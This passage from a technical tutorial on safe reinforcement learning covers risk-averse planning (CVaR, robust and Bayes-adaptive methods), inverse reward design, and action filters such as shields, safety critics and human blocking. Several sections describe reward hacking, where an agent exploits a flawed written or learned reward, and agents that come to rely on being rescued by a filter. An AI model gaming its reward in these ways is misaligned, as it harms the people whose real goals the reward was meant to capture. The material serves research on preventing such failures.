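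The budget applies to the whole path. If the adversary makes a slide ten times as likely, it has nothing left to worsen what happens after the slide. Robust MDPs usually have no such budget. In their standard form, the adversary picks the worst model independently at each state, so the robot plans for the worst case at every step, which Chow and colleagues call very conservative. Without the assumption that these choices are independent, the robust problem is NP-hard in general, although budgets like theirs are among the tractable exceptions.

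The test used a grid of 3,312 free squares with 80 obstacles, where 5% of moves went in a random direction. The agent planned on one map, then ran on maps where each obstacle had a 50% chance of being shifted by one square. Over 400 runs, the plan that maximised the average crashed more than 120 times. The plan for $\alpha = 0.11$ crashed five times, and the cost of its successful runs was only 4% higher.

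Strictly, the theorem does not cover this test. Shifting an obstacle makes a crash possible where the original map gave it zero probability, and multiplying zero by ten still gives zero. The cautious plan still worked because the distance it kept from obstacles to guard against random moves also protected it against errors in the map.

### Why today's best plan may be abandoned tomorrow

An agent that maximises CVaR may later disagree with its own plan, unlike one that maximises expected reward. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with $\alpha = 0.1$. A first move gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second decision, where the agent can take 0 for certain or gamble on 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

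When the agent plans from the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly the cases where it reaches the second decision. The gamble averages 0.7 over those cases and the certain option gives 0, so the best plan includes the gamble. Once the agent reaches the second decision, it considers the worst 10% of the outcomes still possible. The gamble now scores −2, so the agent takes the certain 0.

If a robot changes its plan after an event the plan had already allowed for, the builder who approved that plan has approved behaviour that the robot won't carry out. A builder who tests such a robot should let it replan at every step, as it will in real use.

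There are two ways to make the agent consistent. It can keep the risk preference it had at the start by changing $\alpha$ along the way. In the example, $\alpha$ rises from 0.1 to 1 at the second decision, because the agent is already in the worst 10% of outcomes and should now care about the average there. Alternatively, it can apply CVaR at every step to the CVaR of the next step, which is called nested or dynamic CVaR. This never leads to a reversal, but the agent's caution compounds over successive steps. Three misfortunes in a row, each with a 10% chance, have a joint probability of 0.1%, but nested CVaR at the 10% level treats them as certain. In a longer version of Gagne and Dayan's example, the nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a very small chance of losing 5.

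Exponential utility avoids the conflict if the agent does not discount. Reward already collected multiplies $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta Z}]$ by the same factor for every remaining plan, so it cannot change how those plans rank.

An agent that holds to its original preference needs to remember either its total reward so far or its current risk level. The total can be any number, which makes planning slow. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so Chow and colleagues divided that range into 21 levels and computed a value for every combination of state and level. They believed they had proved that the result approaches the best plan as the levels get finer, and many later papers built on the method.

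Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the proof was wrong. In their counterexample, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one it receives 10. In the other it chooses between 0 for certain and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. The certain option gives the best possible CVaR, 0, while the gamble gives −14. However finely it divides the risk levels, the method computes a value of 4, which no policy achieves. At the risk level that produces this value, the gamble and the certain option have the same CVaR.

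The error comes from the order of moves. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy before the adversary uses its budget. The method instead lets the agent choose after seeing how the adversary has used it, and so overestimates how well the agent performs. Hau and colleagues confirm that the decomposition still works for evaluating a fixed policy, and that methods which track the total reward so far are unaffected.

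In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, Godbout and Durand (2025) found an MDP in which no single policy that depends on the state and risk level is best for every starting risk level, whatever algorithm computes it. They advise choosing one risk level in advance and training for it.

### Planning for what the robot will learn

So far the robot's beliefs have stayed fixed while it plans. A Bayes-adaptive planner treats them as part of the state. Each state becomes a pair $(s, b)$, where $b$ is again the belief over possible environments $M$, and every observed transition updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

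$$b'(M) \propto b(M)\,P_M(s' \mid s, a)$$

The planner can then work out in advance what it would know after each action, and so what information is worth.

Suppose the 5% danger on route A comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty about whether the bridge is permanently broken, and the robot can inspect the bridge from a safe distance, which lowers its return by 1. If it inspects first, it ends with 9 when the bridge is sound and 5 when it has to go around. The mean is 8.8, and the worst 10% of cases average 7, which is better than the 6 from route B. A planner that ignored future learning would assign no value to the inspection, and at this risk level it would take route B on every trip.

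Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, combined this kind of planning with CVaR by extending Chow and colleagues' equivalence to an agent that does not know its environment. The adversary divides one budget between making bad environments more likely and making bad outcomes more likely within an environment, so a single $\alpha$ sets the agent's aversion to both risks. Their algorithm searches a tree of possible futures in which the agent and the adversary take turns.

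In one test, a betting game, the agent starts with 10 and may bet up to six times. It doesn't know the odds, but its prior belief gives it a 91% chance of winning the first bet. In the averaged model, which keeps that chance fixed, the probability of losing six bets in a row is one in 1.8 million. Under the actual belief it is 1.9%, because the odds may be bad, which would make repeated losses more likely. In the worst 3% of games, the agent finished with an average of 0 when using a CVaR planner based on the averaged model, and 9.98 when using Rigter and colleagues' planner.

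On a road map with unknown traffic, their planner averaged 27.8 over the worst 20% of journeys. A CVaR planner using the averaged model scored 20.4, and a planner that maximised the mean scored 21.5, although its average over all journeys was much higher, at 50.2 against 38.3. The method extends the decomposition that Hau and colleagues refuted, so it is not guaranteed to find the best plan, but the scores don't depend on that decomposition being correct because they were measured over 2,000 test episodes. The method also scales badly, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

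The agent scored 9.98 by hardly betting at all. It started with 10 and finished with 10.00 on average, while a planner that maximised the mean finished with 59. A risk-averse agent can be too cautious to gather the data that would justify taking more risk.

In the bridge example with $\alpha = 0.05$, the worst cases are exactly those where the bridge is broken. On a single trip, inspecting it then gives 5 points and route B gives 6, so the robot doesn't inspect. Over ten trips, inspecting once would give 99 if the bridge is sound and 59 if it is broken, while always taking route B gives 60. The robot therefore forgoes 39 points in 95% of cases to avoid losing one point in the other 5%. A longer horizon doesn't change this choice, because inspecting still lowers the total by one point when the bridge is broken, even over 1,000 trips.

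Gagne and Dayan simulated a milder form of the problem, in which a learner's familiar option stopped giving rewards and the learner had to decide when to switch to an untried one. A learner that used the mean switched on the tenth trial. Increasingly risk-averse learners waited until the eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth trials, because the untried option was more uncertain.

Counting accidents does not reveal this failure either. An operator can recognise it when the robot keeps repeating the same routes and its uncertainty about other routes does not shrink. The builder can raise $\alpha$ or give the robot the missing information, for example by sending a person to look.

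### Learning from the worst episodes

Large tasks rule out exact planning, so deep reinforcement learning adjusts a neural network from sampled episodes instead. The standard method for CVaR runs $N$ episodes, finds the total reward $\hat q$ that marks the worst fraction $\alpha$, and changes the policy parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,Z_i \le \hat q} (Z_i - \hat q)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

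This makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely. It ignores every other episode, so the agent learns nothing from its successes and, with $\alpha = 0.05$, discards 95% of its experience. If the worst episodes are all equally bad, which is common early in training, $Z_i - \hat q$ is zero for all of them and learning stops.

A batch of trips over the bridge may contain no failures, and then its worst 10% gives no evidence against route A. If each trip has a 5% chance of failure, the chance that a batch of 20 contains none is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If the chance of failure is 1%, this rises to 82%.

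In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep all the episodes but count any total above a cap $C$ as $C$. The agent maximises the ordinary average of $\min(Z, C)$. They prove that this gives a CVaR-optimal policy if $C$ equals the value at risk of the best policy. On the two routes that value is 6. Route A then averages $0.95 \times 6 - 0.05 \times 50 = 3.2$, and the robot takes B. But the agent has to estimate the right cap during training. With a cap of 10, route A averages 7 again and the robot is no longer risk-averse. Capping beat the standard methods in their tests, which included a betting game and a maze.

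*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds value at risk as a second learning signal. CVaR is the average of value at risk over all levels from 0 to $\alpha$, so the combined method has the same goal as the standard one. It also uses all the data, because algorithms can learn value at risk step by step from every episode, good or bad.

Luo and Delage compared methods in a maze where a short path crossed a square with a large random reward or loss and a longer path avoided it. Each update used 20 episodes and $\alpha$ was 0.1, so the standard method learned from about two episodes per update and never found a sensible policy. Return capping earned high rewards but did not settle on the safe path in all ten runs, while their method did so quickly. In a simulated moon landing where one side of the ground carried a random bonus or loss, only their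 method learned to land almost always on the other side. They have not proved that the added signal converges by itself, so they suggest fading it out during training.

These results come from small simulated tasks with deliberately obvious risks. Luo and Delage left out two popular walking tasks because the robot can earn a high reward while wandering near its starting point, so it is hard to tell what caution would look like. The nested form is no easier to train. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) presents a method that learned sensible policies where earlier ones failed, but its CVaR version is hard to tune because it needs three learning processes running at different speeds.

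When the tail has too few samples, the CVaR estimate jumps from batch to batch, or training runs that differ only in their random seed end on different routes. The builder can fix this in a simulator by starting more episodes in dangerous situations and correcting for their true frequency, but collecting more tail samples on the real floor means having more accidents.

### Averages over many runs and one long run

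Every criterion above summarises many possible runs, but the owner of a single robot gets only one. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) examines when this difference matters. In that paper, a reward process is ergodic if the average reward over many runs equals the average over time within a single run. Earlier sections used "ergodic" differently, to describe environments where the agent can undo every mistake.

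The main example is a repeated bet. An agent starts with 100, and a fair coin decides whether it gains 50% or loses 40% of its stake. If it always stakes everything, its expected wealth grows by 5% per round and reaches about 13,000 after 100 rounds. But a win followed by a loss multiplies its wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so in a typical run its wealth shrinks by about 5% per round and ends near 0.5. A few very lucky runs account for the high average. If the agent stakes a quarter of its wealth each time, its wealth in a typical run grows by 0.6% per round. PPO, the standard algorithm from the Safety Gym comparison, failed to learn this, and its agents ended with less than they started with.

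A trap has a similar effect. In another example from Baumann and colleagues, a delivery robot earns an average of about 89 points per trip on a direct route, with a 1% chance of destruction each time, or 80 on a safe route. The direct route has the higher average, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually. The problem is partly that the average per trip leaves out what the robot can no longer earn once it is destroyed. The expected total over all its trips includes that loss, and is higher for always taking the safe route if the robot has at least 23 trips to make. A long enough planning horizon therefore makes the safe route the better choice without any risk aversion, whereas in the bet a longer horizon makes the expected total more misleading.

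The two senses of "ergodic" are related. If the agent's policy leads to the same long-run mix of states wherever it starts, and reward depends only on the states it moves between, then the average reward over many runs and the average over time agree in the long run. Traps that the agent may or may not fall into can break these conditions, and so can rewards that scale with what the agent already has, even though the betting agent never reaches a trap.

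One remedy is to transform the accumulated reward so that its changes no longer depend on how much has accumulated, as a logarithm does for the bet. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) shows how to learn such a transformation from data. *Beyond expected value* (2025) proposes maximising a weighted mix of expected reward and the growth rate of a single run. A third approach has the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, so that its results reflect compounding. Baumann and colleagues report that all three solve the coin game but that researchers have tried them only in fairly simple environments.

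### Dangers outside the model

Risk-averse planning can only account for outcomes that its models include. Godbout and Durand point out that the adversary behind CVaR multiplies probabilities, so it cannot raise a probability of zero. If a robot estimates the probability of a slide as zero after 50 safe crossings, it will therefore ignore slides however low the builder sets $\alpha$.

The builder can prevent that particular error by never letting an estimate reach zero. Adding one imaginary slide and one imaginary safe crossing to the record gives an estimate of 1/52, or 1.9%, so slides make up nearly all of the worst 2% of outcomes. But this works only if someone has already listed "slide" as a possible outcome. A robust planner has the same weakness as domain randomization, because its worst case is only the worst one somebody thought of. Enlarging the set of cases at random does not help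 much, because it makes the robot more cautious everywhere and may still leave out the real danger.

An operator can detect some omissions from the set of models before they do serious harm. One sign is an observation that is impossible under every model in the set, such as a wheel turning while the robot stands still. Another is too many days with low total reward. If the model is right, total reward should fall below the model's predicted 10th percentile on about ten days in 100. Twenty or more such days would happen by luck only about once in 500 times, so the operator should then stop trusting the plan's stated risk. Neither check warns of a danger that strikes once in 1,000 days and looks like normal operation until then. Both checks also assume that the reward is correct, so they won't reveal that a robot is breaking glassware if its reward doesn't penalize the breakage.

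## Risk-averse planning when the reward function is uncertain

A risk-averse planner ranks outcomes by their total reward, so it cannot guard against harm that the reward leaves out. If the delivery robot brings 50 parcels and knocks over the glassware, the day still ranks among the best under CVaR. Caution can even increase the damage. If driving close to the shelf keeps the robot farther from the stairs, a more cautious robot will drive close to the shelf more often.

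The builder can instead have the robot treat its reward function as uncertain. The robot then needs a way to work out which parts to treat as uncertain, because if it treated every part as equally uncertain, it could not determine whether parcels were worth delivering.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of what she wanted in the environment she had in mind. In the paper's example, she expects the robot to meet only dirt and grass, and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The robot later meets lava. Rewards that penalise lava, ignore it or favour it all produce the same behaviour in a training environment without lava, so her choice among them is not evidence of how she wants the robot to treat it.

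Let $\phi(\xi)$ list how many squares of each type a path $\xi$ crosses, and let the weights $w$ give the value of each type. The path's total reward is then $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The designer writes weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$, while the weights she really wants are $w^*$. The observation model is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

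where $\tilde\phi$ is the average count of each square type when the robot follows $\tilde w$ in training. The designer is therefore more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in training is good by her true standards. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable she is. At $\beta = 0$ she writes rewards at random.

Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true weights:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

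Here $P(w^*)$ is the prior belief, and $Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

Suppose the training floor has two routes to a target worth 1, one over five dirt squares and one over three grass squares. Dirt is worth −0.1 per square. The designer can write a reward that sends the robot over dirt or one that sends it over grass, and she chooses dirt. If grass is really worth −0.5 per square, the dirt route is worth 0.5 and the grass route −0.5, so with $\beta = 5$ she would choose dirt 99% of the time. If grass is really worth −0.1, the grass route is slightly better and she would choose dirt only 27% of the time. A robot that thought the two values equally likely before seeing her choice would now give −0.5 a probability of 79%.

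The robot's belief about lava does not change, because no training route crosses lava and the lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of $Z$. The robot keeps its full initial uncertainty about anything the training environment lacked.

The prior matters because the robot will never be cautious about lava if the prior rules out the possibility that lava is bad. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which accepted the paper, asked how to choose the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give no general way to choose it, and acknowledge that the method cannot work well unless the prior includes a reward function close to the true one.

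Computing $Z$ exactly is impractical because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The other treats the robot's training behaviour as $\beta$ expert demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations.

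### Planning for the worst sampled reward

Maximising the average reward over this belief would waste it, because the result is the same as planning with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ from the belief and choose the path that does best under the least favourable of them:

$$\max_\xi \; \min_i \; w_i^\top\phi(\xi)$$

Suppose a short path to the target crosses three dirt squares and one lava square, and a long path crosses seven dirt squares. The robot samples three values for lava: 0.3, −0.1 and −0.8. The table also shows what happens if the unfamiliar square holds a prize instead of lava, with sampled values of 3, 0.5 and −0.8.

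| Path | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, over lava | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Short, over the prize | 3.7 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Long, over dirt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A robot that maximises its average reward across the possible reward functions crosses the lava, while one that plans for the worst case takes the long path. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid the prize. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Krakovna (2018) warned in *Deep Safety* that the method might avoid anything new, "whether it be lava or gold".

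The robot can also take the worst case separately at each step:

$$\max_\xi \; \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_i \; w_i^\top\phi(s_t)$$

Taking the worst case at each step is more cautious than taking it over the whole path, because each square can get its value from a different sample. Suppose a path crosses two dirt squares, one lava square and one ice square. One sample values lava at −0.8 and ice at 0.5, and another swaps the two values. The path's total is 0.5 under either sample, which is more than the long path's 0.3. But if the robot uses the worst value for each square, lava and ice both count as −0.8, so the total drops to −0.8 and the robot takes the long path.

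Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust, probably because it needs fewer samples. Suppose a path crosses three unfamiliar terrains, and each sample independently has a 10% chance of giving any one of them a bad value. With 50 samples, the chance that each terrain gets a bad value at least once is 98%. The whole-path version needs all three bad values in the same sample to find the full worst case, and the chance that at least one of the 50 samples has them is 5%.

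### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Suppose option X is worth 10 under one sampled reward function and 2 under another, while option Y is worth 1 and 3. The worst case is 2 for X and 1 for Y, so the robot picks X. Subtracting Y's value under each reward function from both options changes X to (9, −1) and Y to (0, 0), so the robot now picks Y.

The subtraction changes only where each reward function has its zero, which is usually arbitrary. It does not change the belief about the true reward or the plan that maximises the average reward. But it makes Y the reference point, so another option can replace Y only if it is better under every sampled reward function. The builder's choice of reference point therefore determines what the robot does when in doubt.

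Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. If the reference is the starting state, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If it is the average feature counts from training, the robot tries to behave as it did in training. The third version compares each path with all the other available paths, using the same reward function. The training counts worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test environments.

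Another criterion, minimax regret, does not require the builder to choose a reference. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy for the same MDP, then minimises the largest shortfall across the possible MDPs. Option X falls short by at most 1 and option Y by at most 9, so the robot picks X wherever the zeros are. But minimax regret counts a missed benefit as heavily as a harm. In the lava example, the largest shortfall is 0.4 for the short path, when lava is bad, and 0.7 for the long path, when lava is good, so the robot takes the short path across the lava.

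Minimax regret is also hard to compute. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that the problem is NP-hard when rewards are uncertain. Maximising the worst case is much easier. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that for a finite list of reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_K$ it is a linear program:

$$\max_{\mu,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \le \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,R_i(s,a) \;\text{ for every } i$$

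where $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The program works because total reward is linear in the reward values. It is not linear in the transition probabilities, which is why uncertain dynamics are harder to plan for.

The best solution may be random. If the robot picks X with probability 0.2 and Y otherwise, its expected reward is 2.8 under either function, which is better than the worst case of 2 for X alone. However, this protects only the average over many draws. A robot that draws Y may still end up with 1, so randomising helps little when the harm is irreversible.

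### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared the share of runs in which their robot entered lava with the share for a robot that took the written reward literally.

In the simplest test, the robot had a feature that identified lava, but the designer had never seen lava and had not considered what weight to give it. Another test modelled reward hacking, where an agent scores well on the written reward but badly on the true one. The robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training, but at test time lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. In both tests, the robot that inferred its reward entered lava less often than the one that took the written reward literally. In the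 sensor test, it headed for the target that both sensors recognised.

The harder tests had no lava feature. Each square produced a noisy observation of 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sample observations of these terrains. Many linear functions fit these terrains about equally well but assign different rewards to lava, so worst-case planning still kept the robot away from it.

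In the other version, she trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target, and defined the reward in terms of those labels. Every method did worse here. The classifier had to give each lava square one of the three familiar labels, and a single lava square labelled "target" could attract the robot.

These results show that the method can work in small grids where a safe detour usually exists, but not how well it works when the robot has to cross unfamiliar ground to do its job. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planner by comparing versions on the two simpler tests, so those results probably overstate its performance. No person wrote any of the rewards, and another reviewer asked for a real task with a reward from a human. Krakovna doubted that a robot would notice disagreements between sensors so easily in a complex environment.

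Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list further limits. The method has to solve planning problems during inference, which is slow in large environments. It also assumes linear rewards and models the designer's mistakes as independent noise, although real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

### When the reward is wrong even in training

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour in training. If that assumption is false, the method can make the robot more confident in the mistaken reward.

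Suppose the glassware stands in the training corridor, and the builder's reward makes the robot cut the corner and break it. Cutting the corner saves a step worth 0.1. The robot initially considers it equally likely that breaking glassware carries a penalty of 1 or no penalty. With $\beta = 5$, a builder who cared about the glassware would write such a reward about 1% of the time, while one who did not care would write it 62% of the time. The robot concludes with 98% confidence that breaking glassware is acceptable, although the builder may have forgotten to mention the glassware.

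Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 makes the robot expect more mistakes, so it keeps a 43% belief that the glassware matters. But it also weakens correct inferences. In the dirt and grass example, the belief that grass is worth −0.5 rises from 50% to only 57%, instead of to 79%.

Experts make such mistakes too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts writing rewards and found that their usual approach led to invalid descriptions of the task. The experts weighed how good each action was in each state, whereas a learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over many steps. Booth and colleagues also found that rewards can be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, so a reward that works with the algorithm used for testing may produce bad behaviour with another.

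### Asking the designer to compare rewards

A robot could resolve its uncertainty by trying actions if it observed the true reward. Grand-Clément describes a robot choosing between two actions without knowing which always gives a reward of 1 and which always gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing at random every time earns 5 on average, while observing the first reward and then sticking with the better action earns 9.5. But a robot that crosses lava observes only the written reward, in which nobody deliberately set a value for lava, so it has to learn the true value from a person.

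*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reduces uncertainty about the reward by asking the designer to choose between reward functions. In its example, Alice writes a reward for a program that buys her flights. The program correctly picks a \$7 nonstop daytime flight, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. It then offers her two reward functions, one that would pick a \$6 overnight flight and another that would pick an \$8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, revealing a preference for daytime flights that her original reward left out.

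A single written reward shows only which behaviour the designer considers best, while comparisons can show how she ranks the rest. The algorithm picks each question to maximise the expected information about the true reward. In simulations, after as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and well-chosen questions did better still. However, the agent planned with the average inferred reward, so it took no precautions while it was uncertain.

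Comparisons in one training environment cannot determine the value of something that never appears there. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that addresses this by proposing new environments to the designer, chosen to reduce uncertainty about the true reward as much as possible. For example, a map with lava would prompt the designer to decide how to reward or penalize lava.

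*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines asking a person about the reward function with cautious planning. The agent collects a batch of environments that it encounters during deployment. For each question, the person picks the reward function that works best in each environment separately. The agent updates its belief about the reward function after every answer and carries that belief over to the next batch. Meanwhile, it plans either for the worst sampled reward at each step or with a variance penalty.

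When all the questions were about a single environment, the agent came close to the best behaviour after about 50 answers but never fully identified the true reward. With batches of five environments it succeeded after 15 or 30 answers, depending on how often it moved to a new batch, and with batches of ten it needed only 10. In another test by Liampas, new features appeared with each batch, and the agent needed about 40 answers. These features were on the agent's list from the start, with values of zero until they appeared, so although the agent had never encountered them, the test doesn't cover features its designer left off the list.

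When the agent was unsure of the reward function, the cautious planner got much less reward than the ordinary one, often because it stayed near its starting point. This gap closed only once the ordinary planner had also become nearly optimal. Subtracting the variance once worked better than the stronger penalty or either worst-case version. Liampas warns that too strong a penalty could make an agent choose an action that is certain to cause harm. For example, if the agent subtracts 100 times the variance, an action with an average reward of 1 and a variance of 0.05 scores −4, so the agent prefers an action that is certain to score −1.

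A program that knew the true reward gave all the answers in these tests and in those of Mindermann and colleagues. A person judging unfamiliar reward functions would make more mistakes, and perhaps the same mistake each time.

### Caution about learned rewards

Language model developers often use a reward learned from people's ratings of answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) selects the candidate answer with the highest conservative estimate of this reward, rather than the one with the highest estimate. If one answer scores 8 with a margin of error of 4, and another scores 7 with a margin of 1, the method picks the second, because its conservative estimate is 6 and the first answer's is 4. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies a similar idea during training by weakening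 updates where the learned reward is likely to be wrong.

Both approaches depend on the agent recognising where its reward is unreliable. Krakovna reports Ian Goodfellow's argument that an agent may find inputs for which it is confident in a wrong reward estimate. An agent that searches hard for high reward is especially likely to find them.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid relying on such estimates. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation $r$ with the written one on data from a trusted reference policy, and plan for the worst of them. They also fix the mean and spread of each reward function under the reference policy, so the trusted policy serves as the reference point. The worst-case improvement over it, in standard deviations of the true reward, is

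$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]^2}$$

where $\tilde R$ is the written reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The $\chi^2$ term measures how differently the two policies divide their time among states and actions.

Suppose $r = 0.6$ and the reference robot spends equal time on four squares, two with a written reward of 1 and two with −1. One new policy spends 45% of its time on each good square and 5% on each bad one. Another spends 85% on a single good square and 5% on each of the others. Both policies average a written reward of 0.8. The formula guarantees an improvement of at least 0.48 for the first policy, but its lower bound for the second is −0.43, because the square that policy favors may have some bad property that the written reward misses.

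Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tasks, including traffic control and the choice of pandemic restrictions. In the pandemic task, the written reward left out a political cost that the true reward included. Their method did better in the worst case than an earlier one that penalises departures from the reference policy, and remained competitive on the true reward. A version that assumed a known list of reward features lost much of its advantage when the true reward used a feature missing from the list. In the language-model task, combining several learned rewards, a common remedy, gave only limited improvement over the reference policy.

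The guarantee requires the true reward to have the assumed correlation $r$ with the written one, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose $r$. It also requires the new policy to stay within what the reference policy has done, because the worst possible reward has no lower limit outside that range. Some policies in the tests left the range anyway. Liu and colleagues excluded those runs from the reward scores and separately reported how much time the policies spent outside it. A robot has to leave the range to learn anything new, so the guarantee cannot cover its exploration.

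## Blocking dangerous actions and asking for help

The planners described so far carry out whatever action they choose. A filter can check each action just before the robot takes it and replace the dangerous ones. The filter can use a model, a learned estimate, or a human observer to identify danger.

### Shields, safety critics and human blocking

A shield works from a model of the environment. Before learning starts, it computes the set $W$ of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. It begins with $W_0$, all the states that are not themselves harmful, and repeatedly removes those where every action might lead outside the set:

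$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action } a \text{ has } s' \in W_k \text{ for every } s' \text{ with } P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \,\}$$

When a pass removes nothing, the remaining set is $W$. During learning, the shield allows an action only if every next state possible under the model is in $W$. Otherwise it substitutes an action that meets this condition.

Suppose the robot can change its speed by at most one square per step. It heads for the stairs at speed 3 with two free squares ahead. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it moves two squares and reaches the top step at speed 2. Its next move is at least one square, which takes it over the edge. The first pass removes the state "speed 2, no free squares", and the second removes "speed 3, two free squares". The shield therefore makes the robot brake while it still has room to stop.

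A shield works with any learning algorithm, even an ε-greedy one, but its model of the environment has to be accurate. If the model assumes normal grip and the real floor is polished, the shield allows speeds at which the robot cannot stop in time. If the model includes the polish, every step beside the stairwell might end in a slide, so the shield blocks the direct route entirely. The builder can allow actions with a small enough probability of danger, but then the risk adds up over many steps.

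A safety critic replaces the model with an estimate learned from experience. Let $c(s')$ be 1 if the next state is harmful and 0 otherwise. The critic learns

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c(s') + (1 - c(s'))\,\gamma\,Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\,\big]$$

where $a'$ is the agent's next action. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the probability that the agent eventually comes to harm, and the filter blocks any action for which it exceeds a threshold. The gate in Eysenbach and colleagues' method works in a similar way, and has the same weakness: the critic needs examples of harm before it can predict any.

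A critic can also react too late. Builders often set $\gamma$ below 1 to make learning more stable. With $\gamma = 0.9$, certain harm 20 steps away has a value of only 0.14. If the threshold is 0.2, the critic blocks nothing until the harm is 16 steps away, which is too late for a robot that needed to turn back 20 steps before it.

A person can block dangerous actions without a model or a trained critic. Saunders and colleagues tested this on Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched the agent for about four hours and blocked catastrophic actions, and a program trained on those decisions then took over. The scheme prevented all catastrophes of the simpler kinds without slowing the agent's learning. It reduced the number of more complex catastrophes but did not eliminate them, because the program failed to recognise some new situations. Saunders and colleagues concluded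 that harder environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour.

Supervision takes a lot of labour because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the program needs 100 examples of dangerous actions, a person has to watch about a million actions. At one per second, that takes 278 hours. The person may also miss some dangerous actions. If they overlook 1% of them and the agent proposes 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. If fatigue raises the miss rate to 5%, the chance is over 99%.

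### Agents that rely on being rescued

A filter can block all dangerous actions without teaching the robot to avoid them. If the filter always keeps the robot from falling down a stairwell, and does so without reducing its reward, the robot has no reason to stop going there and will fall once the builder removes the filter.

Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, limit how often the agent may be rescued. An automatic teacher moves the agent, here called the student, to a safe state whenever it enters one of a set of trigger states. The student has to keep its expected number of rescues below $\tau_i$ and its expected number of failures despite the teacher below $\kappa_i$. If

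$$\tau_i + \kappa_i \le \kappa$$

then any policy that meets both limits also keeps expected failures below $\kappa$ after the teacher has gone. A builder who accepts 0.02 falls per day could allow 0.015 rescues and 0.005 falls.

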